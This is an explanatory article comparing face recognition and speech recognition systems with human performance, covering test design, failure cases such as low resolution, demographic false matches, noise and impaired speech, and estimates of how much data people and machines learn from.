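Scores vary a great deal even among tests given only to people. Untrained people get about 90% right on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, where both photographs of a person were taken in the same session with different cameras. They get 66% on the Kent Face Matching Test, where the photographs were taken almost nine months apart on average and one is a student ID photo. Towler and colleagues report that error rates on such tasks are usually 20 to 30%, and cite similar rates for passport officers. A claim that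 a system "beats people" may therefore compare it with people who are wrong about a tenth of the time or about a third of the time, depending on the test.

All these figures are for strangers' faces. People are much better at recognising faces they know, even in bad photographs and from odd angles, and none of these studies tests that ability. A fair comparison would be hard to arrange, because people have years of experience with a friend's face, while an algorithm typically gets one stored photograph.

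Time matters more for examiners than for super-recognisers. In an earlier study that Towler and colleagues cite, examiners did no better than students when they saw each pair for two seconds, and did better only when they had 30 seconds. Super-recognisers already did better at two seconds. On the 20-pair examination, examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on average and super-recognisers 1.1 hours. A network needs well under a second per pair, so at equal speed perhaps only super-recognisers could match the algorithms.

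The professional examiners and laboratories also had two months and could use their own software and procedures, while the novices did the test online with only the pictures. Nobody recorded how the laboratories reached their decisions or what software they used, so the best human result, 0.974, is the score of an organisation with equipment and may include some help from face recognition software.

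### People and algorithms together

Combining two partners' independent judgements can be more accurate than using either partner's alone, and Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) worked out when in *Unlocking the power of partnership*. They used existing ratings of 84 face pairs from 73 people (27 examiners, 32 students and 14 untrained visitors to a professional meeting), who had spent up to 30 seconds on each pair. A network scored an AUC of 0.947 on the same pairs. The researchers converted its scores to the people's five-point scale and averaged them with each person's ratings.

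Averaging a person's ratings with the network's gave better results than the more accurate of the two alone when their accuracy was similar, and worse results when it was far apart. The limit was an AUC difference of about 0.092, so adding the ratings of a person with an AUC of 0.855 could still improve on the network's 0.947. Averaging helps because the person and the network make different mistakes, so a confident correct rating from one can outweigh a less confident wrong rating from the other. If one is much less accurate, its ratings add more mistakes than they correct. When the researchers averaged ratings only for pairings within the limit and used the network alone for everyone else, the mean AUC was 0.969.

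An agency must measure each employee's accuracy before it can use this rule. The exact limit is also specific to this network and these 84 pairs, and it was even wider on a second test. The general pattern seems more reliable, since it also held for pairs of people, and earlier researchers had found it among doctors reading scans.

Border officers and police analysts usually accept or reject a match that the algorithm has already made. Phillips and colleagues point out that people in this position sometimes overrule correct decisions, making the whole system less accurate. In October 2026, Edakoth and colleagues tested how well people catch an algorithm's false matches. For each of four commercial algorithms, they found pairs of different people that the algorithm would accept as a match at a given threshold. They showed these pairs to 801 untrained volunteers without revealing the algorithm's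 decision.

At the loosest setting, where the algorithms accept between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, the volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At the strictest setting, where the algorithms accept between one in 100,000 and one in a million such pairs, the volunteers wrongly accepted 21% of the false matches. The only false matches left under a strict threshold are between very close look-alikes, who also fool people.

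A stricter threshold is still much safer. An algorithm that accepts one in 1,000 different-person pairs makes roughly 1,000 false matches per million, and reviewers who pass 8.5% of them let through 85. At one in 100,000 it makes ten, of which reviewers would pass about two. An agency that followed the volunteers' verdicts would also reject a third of genuine matches like those in the study, since the volunteers recognised only 67% of the same-person pairs. However, the researchers had picked the same-person pairs with the lowest scores and had shown three different-person pairs for each of them, which may have biased the volunteers towards answering "different".

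By design, the algorithms were wrong about every different-person pair in this test, which Edakoth and colleagues did not intend as a contest between people and machines. Similarly, the masked-face test consisted of the pairs that volunteers found hardest.

### Where the systems fail

Very low resolution defeats algorithms and people alike. The table gives the results of Merino and colleagues, who used 64 pairs at each resolution.

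| Pixels between the eyes | Untrained people, correct | ArcFace, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 26.6% |

People scored below 50% partly because they could answer "unsure", which did not count as correct. They were still fairly confident. At five pixels, ArcFace accepted 21 of the 32 different-person pairs and rejected 26 of the 32 same-person pairs, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that people relied on hair, ears and the outline of the head, which may not be available to an algorithm. This is consistent with the alignment step, which crops out much of these features.

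The good results down to ten pixels probably overstate how well the network would do on real security footage. The test pictures were shrunken mugshots, evenly lit and taken from the front, whereas security footage has more blur and shadow and is filmed from near the ceiling. American forensic guidance cited by Merino and colleagues says that systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes.

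Identical twins are difficult for a different reason. A threshold has to be loose enough to accept two photographs of one person taken years apart, and photographs of identical twins may differ less than those do. A better camera does not necessarily help. NIST (2022) separately tested systems on twins, partly with photographs from Twins Days, an annual festival in Ohio. Edakoth and colleagues removed twins before choosing their false matches.

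False matches are also more common in some groups than in others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test on a gallery of about 350,000 people in which one algorithm produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. A system normally applies one threshold to everyone, so a group whose embeddings lie closer together gets more false matches.

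NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery. This one held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had more chances of matching someone similar. If nearly all false matches are with people of the same group, the difference in numbers accounts for a factor of about 3.4 and the algorithm itself for a factor of about 60. The gallery had only 10,675 West African women, so the same correction raises their factor from 19 to about 50. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the gallery's composition is a small part of the problem for that algorithm. Another algorithm keeps the differences within a factor of three on the same photographs, so large gaps are avoidable.

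Some of these errors have had serious consequences. NIST cites the case of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose system for spotting suspected shoplifters produced thousands of false matches, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. In late 2023 the commission banned the company from using such systems for five years.

Police searches carry a further risk because they often use no threshold. The software returns the most similar faces in the gallery, even if none is a close match, and leaves the choice to an analyst. A search for someone who isn't in the gallery therefore still produces a list of names.

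Merino and colleagues use the court documents in *Williams v. City of Detroit* to reconstruct the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a bad face recognition match. A security camera had filmed a theft, and an analyst submitted a still image to the system despite rating its quality as poor. Two algorithms, one from about 2018 and one from 2011, searched some 49 million licence and arrest photographs and returned 243 candidates each. An expired licence photograph of Robert Williams, who was innocent, was ninth on the newer algorithm's list. That algorithm did not return his current licence photograph, which was also in the gallery, and the older algorithm returned no photograph of him. The analyst nevertheless found several features in common and chose him as the lead.

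By early 2025, at least seven such arrests were known in the United States. Merino and colleagues write that in these cases the police often skipped ordinary steps, such as checking an alibi, that could have cleared the suspect.

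## How speech recognition systems learn, and how they compare with listeners

A face matcher gives two photographs a single score, but a speech recogniser has to produce a string of words when the number of words and where each one starts are not given in advance. Speakers rarely pause between words, and the same word sounds different from one voice, room or sentence to the next.

### From sound to text

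Whisper, the OpenAI system whose learning curve appears above, has a fairly typical design, which Radford and colleagues describe in detail. The computer stores sound as 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second. A single measurement is almost useless for identifying a word. "Ee" and "oo" differ in how their energy is spread across low and high frequencies, so the software first computes a spectrogram. It takes a 25-millisecond slice, measures the energy in each of 80 frequency bands, moves forward by 10 milliseconds and repeats. Whisper handles 30 seconds at a time, so 480,000 pressure measurements become a grid of 3,000 columns of 80 numbers. In a picture of this grid, an "s" is a smudge near the top and a vowel is a set of horizontal stripes lower down.

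The encoder, a neural network, turns the grid into embeddings. Two convolutional layers halve the number of columns, leaving 1,500 positions that cover 20 milliseconds each. In the largest version of Whisper, 32 transformer layers follow. Each layer updates the embedding at every position with a weighted mix of the embeddings at the other positions, using weights computed from the embeddings themselves. The embedding of one sound can therefore reflect what came before and after it. This helps because the "t" in "stop" and the "t" in "water" look quite different in a spectrogram, and because a speaker's accent affects the whole sentence.

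The decoder, another stack of transformer layers, writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it combines the encoder's embeddings with the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software can take the most probable token each time, or it can keep several candidate transcripts and drop the less probable ones as it goes (beam search). The output starts with markers for the language and the task (transcription or translation into English), or with a marker that means nobody is speaking. The decoder can also add time stamps, which the software uses to move its 30-second window along a longer recording.

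Some recognisers use connectionist temporal classification (CTC) instead of a decoder of this kind. The network outputs a letter or a blank for every position, and the software then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so "cc-aaa-t" becomes "cat". This is fast, but the network chooses each letter without considering its other choices. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) notes that these models are prone to linguistic mistakes, which engineers often correct by adding a separate language model.

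### Two ways to train a recogniser

Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed web audio by predicting each token from the sound and the correct text before it. There were too many transcripts to check by hand, so the team wrote filters. Many transcripts on the web come from older speech recognisers, and text all in capitals or without commas is a good sign of this. The filters removed these transcripts and any in a different language from the speech, except English ones, which the team kept as examples of translation.

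Many of the web transcripts that passed the filters give the speaker's name, which is usually impossible to work out from 30 seconds of sound. Early versions of Whisper therefore wrote plausible names that were almost always wrong. Brief extra training on transcripts without speakers' names stopped this.

wav2vec 2.0, a system from Meta, starts with audio that has no transcripts. The training software hides stretches of a recording, and the network has to pick the true missing sound out of a set of decoys. To do this well, it has to learn which sounds a language uses and which tend to follow one another. Engineers then add an output layer and train the network on a smaller amount of transcribed audio, using CTC.

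Untranscribed audio is much easier to collect than transcribed speech. Radford and colleagues mention one project with a million hours of untranscribed audio, when a typical academic collection of transcribed speech had about 1,000. This makes the method attractive for languages with few transcripts. However, the network learns nothing about writing until the second stage, so it depends heavily on the transcribed speech engineers use in that stage, which is often audiobooks. The audiobook model that did much worse than Whisper on 13 other collections was a version of wav2vec 2.0. Even the smallest Whisper roughly matched the best audiobook-trained model on other kinds of speech, though it has only 39 million weights and an error rate of 6.7% on clear audiobooks.

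### How word statistics fill in unclear sounds

A recogniser can often get a word right when the sound alone would not be enough, because some words are much more likely than others in a given sentence. If the sound depends only on the word spoken, then

P(word | sound, context) ∝ P(sound | word) × P(word | context)

The left side is the probability of a word given the sound and the words around it, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a mumbled word fits "chip" three times as well as it fits "ship". But after "the captain went down with the", "ship" might be 600 times as likely as "chip". Multiplying 600 by 1/3 gives odds of 200 to 1 for "ship".

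Older recognisers stored these factors in separate acoustic and language models. Whisper's decoder learns them together, since it predicts each token from both the sound and the preceding text. In some newer systems, the decoder is a large language model, which has already learned from far more text than any collection of transcripts contains.

The second factor is a prior, as described earlier, and it affects the output just as strongly when it is wrong. It also helps little with names, because almost any street name can follow "I live on". Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026) reports that 15 leading models got an average of 39% of street names wrong in a test with 78 speakers of 13 languages. Extra training on fewer than 1,000 artificial examples cut these errors by up to 60%, so part of the problem was too little training on such names in different accents.

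### The parity claims

For a long time, listeners were far more accurate than machines. In 1997 the researcher Richard Lippmann concluded that people's word error rates were often less than a tenth of the machines' (cited in Huisman, 2026, *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*). In 2015 the developers of Deep Speech 2 reported that their system had an error rate of 5.3% on clearly read audiobooks, against 5.8% for people, and suspected that there was little room for further improvement. By 2021 the best system had an error rate of 1.4%, which showed that the human score had been well above the lowest error rate possible on the test.

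Telephone conversations are harder to transcribe. In 2016 Microsoft announced a system that matched the 5.9% error rate its researchers had measured for professional transcribers on Switchboard, a collection of calls between strangers. Other researchers then measured people again, using a more elaborate procedure with several transcribers, and got 5.1%, so by that standard the 2016 system was still behind. In 2017 Microsoft reported that a new system had also reached 5.1%, with about 12% fewer errors than the year before. One improvement was a language model that used the whole conversation so far, which helped it adapt to the topic.

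The second group measured the human error rate differently, which lowered it by 0.8 percentage points, about as much as Microsoft's system improved in a year. According to Microsoft's announcement, people agree more closely on the exact words of a recording when they take more care.

Errors in the human-made reference transcript also make the comparison less reliable. Suppose the person who wrote it misheard 3% of the words, and a second transcriber mishears a different 3%. The second transcriber's measured error rate will be about 6%, and that of a machine that got every word right would be 3%. A machine trained on other transcripts by the same people can also score better by copying their habits, such as how they spell half-spoken words. When the machine and the human group are within a percentage point of each other, effects like these can easily determine which appears more accurate.

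Radford and colleagues make the more basic objection that a recogniser has usually trained on many hours from the same collection as the test, whereas the transcribers have had little or no such practice. The test therefore compares machines on familiar material with people on unfamiliar material. When Radford's team compared audiobook-trained systems with one human transcriber, the systems matched or beat that person on audiobooks but made about twice as many errors on other recordings. Whisper, which did not train on the Switchboard collection, had an error rate of 13.8% there in 2022, far above Microsoft's 5.1% five years earlier. The two teams prepared their texts for scoring differently, which may explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

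Users noticed the difference too. Ian Beaver, writing in *AI Magazine* in 2022, cited error rates of 10 to 14% for commercial services on YouTube clips and 32 to 59% for people speaking a second language. He added that Microsoft's researchers had openly said that matching people on one test did not mean matching them everywhere. Their 2017 announcement lists noisy rooms, distant microphones, accents and languages with little training data as unsolved problems.

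Radford and colleagues also compared Whisper with five professional transcription services on material closer to everyday transcription: 25 recordings, including broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings. Four of the services used only people, and their error rate was a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth gave its transcribers computer assistance and did best, with an error rate 1.15 percentage points below Whisper's. Since Whisper had not trained on these recordings, the result is better evidence of general transcription ability than the Switchboard scores, although the sample is small. The team also wrote its rules for standardising text by looking at where scoring seemed to penalise Whisper unfairly, and it acknowledges that the rules may suit Whisper's style.

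### Accuracy in 2026

Recognisers have improved since then. The Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard ranked 86 systems as of 27 March 2026. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe its scoring method in *Open ASR Leaderboard*. The short English clips come from eight collections, including audiobooks, meetings, company earnings calls, TED talks and speeches in the European Parliament. The longer recordings, which include interviews and whole talks, are harder to transcribe.

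| System | Short English clips | Long English recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% |

ElevenLabs also had the lowest average across German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, at 2.67%. Much of the material in these languages is read aloud, so the result doesn't mean that Italian is easier to recognise than English.

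Speed varies far more than accuracy. Cohere's system transcribes an hour of audio in about seven seconds on the leaderboard's hardware. A CTC model from NVIDIA takes about 1.3 seconds and Whisper Large v3 takes about 25, though their average errors on short clips are almost the same.

The 5.42% is not directly comparable with the 5.1% that people achieved on Switchboard, because Switchboard is not among the eight collections. Nobody has a human score for this average, and people's error rates would differ greatly between a clear audiobook and a meeting. The scoring also removes capital letters, punctuation and fillers such as "um", which a court reporter might have to get right. Some systems may have trained on recordings from the tests. Srivastav and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, although using several collections makes it easier to spot a suspiciously good result on one of them.

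### Noise and overlapping voices

In 2024, Chloe Patman of the University of Cambridge and Eleanor Chodroff of the University of Zurich (UZH) tested native listeners of British English and speech recognition systems on the same recordings. The sentences were hard to predict from their first few words, and the speakers recorded them with and without a cotton face mask. The researchers then added either static-like noise or the sound of a pub. According to UZH's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, people did better than wav2vec 2.0 and the standard version of Whisper. But Whisper large-v3, which was trained on more than 500 years of speech, significantly outperformed the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the two were level.

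de Oliveira and colleagues found a larger lead for the machines. They were studying speech enhancement, meaning software that removes noise from recordings, and wanted to know whether recognisers could stand in for listeners when developers test it. Twenty people transcribed recordings of about 11 seconds each, which they could pause and replay. Some recordings were clean, some had background noise that was sometimes louder than the voice, and some had passed through enhancement software. The last column of the table is for the enhancement program that gave people the best results.

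| Listener | Clean | Noisy | Noisy, then enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9% | 14.4% | 18.8% |
| Parakeet | 3.0% | 5.0% | 10.2% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| Whisper Base | 2.6% | 14.6% | 17.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.9% | 29.8% | 18.9% |

The table gives word error rates calculated from de Oliveira and colleagues' accuracy figures. In noise, Parakeet, an NVIDIA model trained on about 120,000 hours of English, made roughly a third as many errors as people. wav2vec 2.0 made twice as many errors as people in noise, though it made fewer than they did on clean speech. It was tested without a language model to correct its letters, but it was also trained on different audio than Parakeet, so the table cannot show how many of its errors in noise come from missing word statistics.

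Enhancement raised the error rate for people, Parakeet and both versions of Whisper. It probably removes some of the speech along with the noise and leaves distortions unfamiliar to both people and machines. With a different enhancement program, Whisper Base made more errors than people did, so the smaller models do not always outperform people.

Overlapping speech is harder to recognise than speech in steady noise, because the unwanted sound is also speech. In *Moravec's Paradox*, Noever and McKee (2025) propose an "auditory Turing test" with overlapping speakers, echoes, stretched words and heavy noise. The best system, GPT-4o's audio model, solved nine of 131 clips (6.9%), and the base version of Whisper solved six. Nine volunteers solved an average of 52% of the 23 challenges they attempted, with individual scores from 30 to 83%.

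The gap is large enough to suggest a real difference, but its size means little. The human group was tiny and heard fewer clips than the machines. Many of the clips were designed to defeat machines, and resemble audio CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. The versions of Whisper that the researchers ran themselves were among the smallest, although the one OpenAI hosts online also solved only six. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer systems may do better. Noever and McKee also describe human performance as near-perfect, although the human score was 52%.

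When two people spoke at once, the recogniser often followed the louder voice or switched between them. Its accuracy on overlapping speech rose considerably when the researchers used software to separate the voices beforehand. The difficulty therefore seems to be working out which sounds belong together. People do this partly from a voice's direction and timbre, whereas a typical recogniser gets one channel of sound and has learned to write one stream of text.

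Distance from the microphone adds to the problem. Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on recordings of the same meetings from two kinds of microphone. Its error rate was 16.9% with headsets, which mainly pick up the wearer, and 36.4% with a single microphone further away, which picks up everyone in the room.

### Children, older people and regional speech

In *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026) compared speech recognisers with native Dutch listeners on the speech of Dutch children, older Dutch adults and speakers of Flemish, the Dutch of northern Belgium. Overall, the recognisers performed about as well as the listeners, and in some cases better, even though developers train most recognisers mainly on adults with common accents. The best recogniser was Google Telephony, a commercial system for telephone speech.

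In Huisman's thesis, 20 Dutch adults, half of them parents or carers, each transcribed 40 short clips of children aged 7 to 11 talking to a machine. The adults' word error rate was 17.6%, compared with 12.8% for Google Telephony and 18.5% for a research model trained on about 690 hours of Dutch. None of these differences was statistically significant. Parents and carers did no better than the other adults, perhaps because being familiar with their own child's speech does not help much with a stranger's child.

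Listeners heard each clip only once, as in a conversation. In a pilot test, one person had an error rate of 20.4% after a single hearing and 13.7% when allowed up to three. That person already knew the clips by the second attempt, so the difference overstates the effect of replaying them, but it suggests that the one-hearing rule may have raised people's error rate by more than the gap between them and Google's system. The rule is reasonable for comparing a voice assistant with someone in the room, but a comparison with professional transcribers should let people replay the recording.

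The other parts of the project gave similar results. In *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech*, Popa found that the recognisers made fewer errors than Dutch listeners on 40 Flemish clips, which the listeners could play twice. Flemish listeners might well have done better, since the accent is their own. In *Human vs AI*, Weng found no clear winner on the speech of Dutch speakers over 65, and people and recognisers tended to struggle with the same speakers. With only 40 clips, one child who speaks unclearly could change an average. Huisman and colleagues also compared their selection of clips with the full collections and found that the choice of clips affected the conclusions.

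Recognisers can still fail badly on children's speech. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) further trained a version of Whisper on recordings of Dutch children. Its error rate was 5.54% on quiet recordings from the collection it had trained on, and 70.37% on another collection. The children in the second collection were still learning to read, and their recordings had more background noise and came from microphones of varying quality. Nearly 90% of these recordings were single words, which give the recogniser no context, and about half contained a reading mistake. A recogniser that has learned how sentences normally go is badly suited to transcribing misread fragments of words.

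Much of speech recognition systems' weakness with less common groups of speakers comes from missing training data. Further training on speech from these groups cut Whisper's word error rate by 81% for native Dutch children and by 65% for older native speakers, according to *Improving the inclusivity of Dutch speech recognition* (2025).

### Impaired speech

The clearest recent case of a listener understanding speech better than a recogniser involves a Czech teenager who has a spinal injury, breathes through an opening in the windpipe, and has severe dysarthria, meaning poor control of the muscles used for speech. Whisper large-v3 did not get a single word of the teenager's speech right. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*, Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026) built a recogniser for this one person. They trained the small Whisper Base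 model first on ordinary Czech, then on Czech recordings distorted by software to resemble the speaker, and finally on about 27 hours of the speaker's own recordings.

The speaker found reading lists aloud dispiriting, so the researchers collected those hours with scripted dialogues about topics the speaker liked instead. A synthetic voice read one part and the speaker read the other.

The researchers then compared the recogniser with people on 25 clips of one to three words. They measured the character error rate, which is calculated like the word error rate but with letters instead of words, and can also exceed 1.

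| Listener | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Eight strangers, average | 1.182 |
| Four assistants, average | 0.708 |
| Personalised recogniser | 0.565 |
| Best of the four assistants | 0.423 |

The best listener did clearly better than the recogniser, which did better than the other three listeners, who averaged about 0.80. The best listener was also one of the researchers, and had prepared the recordings, knew what kinds of sentence to expect and was used to hearing the speaker without seeing them. The other assistants normally read the speaker's lips and can ask for a word again, but the test allowed neither. The result shows that a person with enough practice can get more out of these sounds than the recogniser did, but the test does not measure how well the assistants understand the speaker in daily life.

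The ranking was different for a Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) report average word error rates above 70% for both human listeners and three off-the-shelf recognisers. After further training on the speaker's recordings, the recognisers outperformed the listeners, though their word error rates were still above 23%. In both studies, practice with the individual speaker mattered far more than whether the listener was a person or a machine.

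### Rare accents and languages

Whisper's training data contains very different amounts of each language, and Radford and colleagues found that its word error rate roughly halved for every 16-fold increase in transcribed audio. At that rate, a language with a 40% error rate would need 256 times as much audio to reach 10%. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean had higher error rates than expected from their amount of training data, perhaps because they differ in script and structure from the European languages that dominate the collection.

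At the bottom of this curve, a recogniser can do worse than producing no transcript at all. *BlasBench* (Raj and Conway, 2026) tested 12 systems on Irish, and every version of Whisper had a word error rate above 100%, the rate for an empty transcript. The best open model had error rates of 30.65% and 39.09% on two collections.

A speech recognition system can do well on sentences read aloud but poorly on ordinary talk. For *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 690 hours of mostly unscripted speech from YouTube and had people transcribe it. For each language, the table gives the lowest word error rate of any system they tested, on these videos and on a standard set of sentences read aloud.

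| Language | Read sentences | Online videos |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 2.71% | 9.63% |
| Indonesian | 2.94% | 14.87% |
| Malay | 3.88% | 25.20% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 7.78% | 37.12% |

The best system had an error rate of 51.34% on the videos in Moroccan Arabic. Among accents of English, the lowest error rates ranged from 7.04% for Indian speakers to 23.68% for Scottish ones, so differing from American English does not by itself make an accent hard to recognise. The training data probably contains more Indian speakers than Scottish ones, because India has far more speakers of English.

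No human listeners took this test, so the figures do not measure how far recognisers lag behind people. Some of the videos would be hard for anyone to follow. Spoken Arabic dialects lack a single standard spelling, so a recogniser may lose points for spellings that many readers would accept. A native listener would presumably still do much better than 51%, because people hold conversations in Moroccan Arabic every day.

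### Invented text

When the sound is too unclear, people and recognisers make different kinds of error. In Huisman's test, listeners left out many more words than the machines did. Patman and Chodroff's listeners often wrote fragments of a sentence, and wav2vec 2.0 produced gibberish in the hardest conditions. Whisper tended to write complete, grammatical sentences, filling the gaps with wrong information.

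The formula for combining sound and context helps to explain this. In silence or heavy noise, the sound fits every word about equally badly, so it no longer favours any of them. A decoder that computes a probability for every token will still have a most probable one, but that choice now depends almost entirely on the word statistics, which favour whatever usually comes next in a transcript.

Whisper's developers tried to prevent this by including stretches without speech in the training data and teaching the decoder to output a no-speech marker for them, but the problem persists. de Oliveira and colleagues found that in the noisiest recordings, Whisper models left out the fewest words of any recogniser they tested but inserted the most extra words. Whisper can also get stuck repeating a phrase, because each repetition makes the next one more probable. One transcript had more than 20 times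 as many errors as there were words in the recording.

De Oliveira and colleagues capped each transcript's error rate at 100% to keep such cases from distorting their averages. This is sensible for ranking systems, but it makes Whisper look more reliable than it would be for someone who needs every transcript to be usable. Software can catch the loops by checking for repeated text. A single invented sentence that fits the topic is much harder to catch, and a reader may have to replay the recording to find it.

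## How much data people and machines learn from

Developers can count the photographs or hours of audio in a training set, but nobody has recorded everything a person sees and hears from birth. Researchers instead estimate the amount for people by scaling up short samples, such as an hour of memory tests or a few hours of video from a baby's head camera. These estimates leave out whatever people inherit through evolution.

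### Faces

In *How many faces do people know?*, Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018) estimated how many faces an adult knows. They gave 25 students an hour to list people they knew personally and another hour to list famous people. The students listed an average of 362 personal acquaintances and 290 famous people. They were slowing down but still had faces left to list, so the researchers extended the trend until it reached zero, which gave a total of 944. People also recognise many faces that they fail to recall. When shown two photographs each of 3,441 public figures, the students recognised 4.62 faces for every one they had listed. Scaling up by this ratio gave an average of 4,240, which the researchers rounded up to 5,000. The students' individual estimates all fell between 1,000 and 10,000.

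The ratio comes from famous faces and may be different for friends and neighbours, though probably not by enough to change the estimate tenfold. A bigger problem for comparisons with machines is that the 5,000 figure counts only the faces people have learned, and they have seen many more. A commuter who passes 100 new faces a day sees 730,000 in 20 years, and even brief glimpses may teach something about how faces differ.

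Face recognition systems learn from the faces of far more people. In *WebFace260M*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021) started with the names of four million celebrities and downloaded 260 million face images from a search engine. Many showed the wrong person, so the team used a network trained on an older dataset to keep the largest group of similar faces under each name. They then trained a better network on the result and repeated the process, which left 42 million images of two million people, or about 21 each. *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026) still describes this family of datasets as the largest public one of its kind. Companies had larger private datasets by 2015, when Google was using 200 million images of eight million people and Facebook 500 million images of ten million.

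Babies see very few people, but for many hours. Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, analysed head-camera video from 22 infants. The youngest infants had faces in view for about 15 minutes of each waking hour, and the oldest for five minutes. By 11 months, this adds up to about 620 hours of faces in 3,100 waking hours. Each infant's recordings averaged 4.5 hours and showed a mean of only 8.2 different people, a few of whom appeared much more often than the rest.

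A child may not look at every face in view. Nikolov and D'Souza (2026), in *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years*, found faces in about 20% of video frames from 29 young children playing at home. But *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science* reports that in eye-tracking studies, only 2 to 12% of children's visual attention goes to faces. At those rates, the 620 hours would fall to between 60 and 370. The eye-tracking sessions often lasted only minutes, so they may not represent a whole year.

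### Speech

Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, estimated that a two-year-old has heard about 1,000 hours of speech, a ten-year-old 10,000 and an 80-year-old 150,000. The figures for young children are based partly on monthly recordings in 42 American homes. Moore found no data for adults, so he assumed that they spend two hours a day listening to other people in conversation and 3.7 hours listening to radio or television.

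Even direct measurements depend on what counts as hearing speech. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024) recorded children in lowland Bolivia for *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*. Their estimate of how much speech the children heard was four times as high when they included background and overlapping voices as when they counted only clear speech from nearby.

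The original Whisper trained on 680,000 hours of sound, or about 78 years nonstop. Whisper large-v3 trained on more than 500 years, or at least 4.4 million hours. Chodroff told UZH that people reach the same performance in "a handful of years". Some good recognisers need much less data than Whisper. Parakeet, which made about a third as many errors as listeners in noise, trained on 120,000 hours, less than Moore's figure for an 80-year-old. The version of wav2vec 2.0 that did worse than people in Chodroff's test trained on 960 hours, about as much as a two-year-old has heard.

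Moore also estimated how much speech a recogniser would need to make almost no errors. He plotted published error rates against the logarithm of the hours of training audio, found a nearly straight line, and extended it until it reached zero, somewhere between 600,000 and ten million hours, or 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening. The recognisers behind this estimate had at most 140 hours of training, so he was extrapolating by a factor of more than 4,000, and learning curves usually flatten before they reach zero. Whisper was trained on more than 600,000 hours and still averaged 9.9% error on English tests. Moore's forecast for 10,000 hours, an error rate of 10 to 20%, looks more accurate. Whisper's error rate was 14.4% after 13,621 hours, though on different tests and with only part of that audio in English.

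### Words

The gap between human and machine data is largest for language models, which learn mainly from text. Children hear between 100,000 and one million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by age three, according to Frank's *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). At those monthly rates, they would hear 24 to 240 million words by age 20. Frank's *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) estimates that reading could bring a keen reader's total to about 400 million.

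The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel arrives at a similar figure in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words over 18 years at 16 waking hours a day. He compares this with training sets of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the gap close to a millionfold. The ratio is 50,000 for ten trillion tokens and reaches a million at 200 trillion.

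Some published estimates of how much language people take in are probably too high. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 100 million to one billion words by age 13. A billion would require 6.4 million words a month, more than six times Frank's upper limit. The lower limit matters more for judging how little data people need. Frank (2023) notes that children who hear far less language than others can still learn the rules of a new board game.

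The gap in words is much smaller for speech recognition. At Moore's speaking rate of 120 words a minute, Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio contain about 4.9 billion words, roughly 24 times Patel's figure for an adult.

### Raw sensory input

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that counting words misses most of what a child takes in. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces his calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries ten bytes a second:

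57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes = 1,152 terabytes

A language model trained on ten trillion tokens, at two bytes each, has received 20 trillion bytes (20 terabytes) of text. By this count, the child has received over 50 times as much data.

The assumed rate per fibre is too high. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about ten million bits a second, or ten bits per fibre. A byte is eight bits, so this divides LeCun's total by eight. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene. If the second eye adds only 20% of new information, the calculation becomes:

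57.6 million seconds × 1.2 million fibres × 10 bits = 691 trillion bits, or 86 terabytes

That is about four times the 20 terabytes of text, and about the same as a collection of 40 trillion tokens. LeCun's recent figures are close to this. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he puts both the child's visual input and all the text on the internet at about 100 terabytes.

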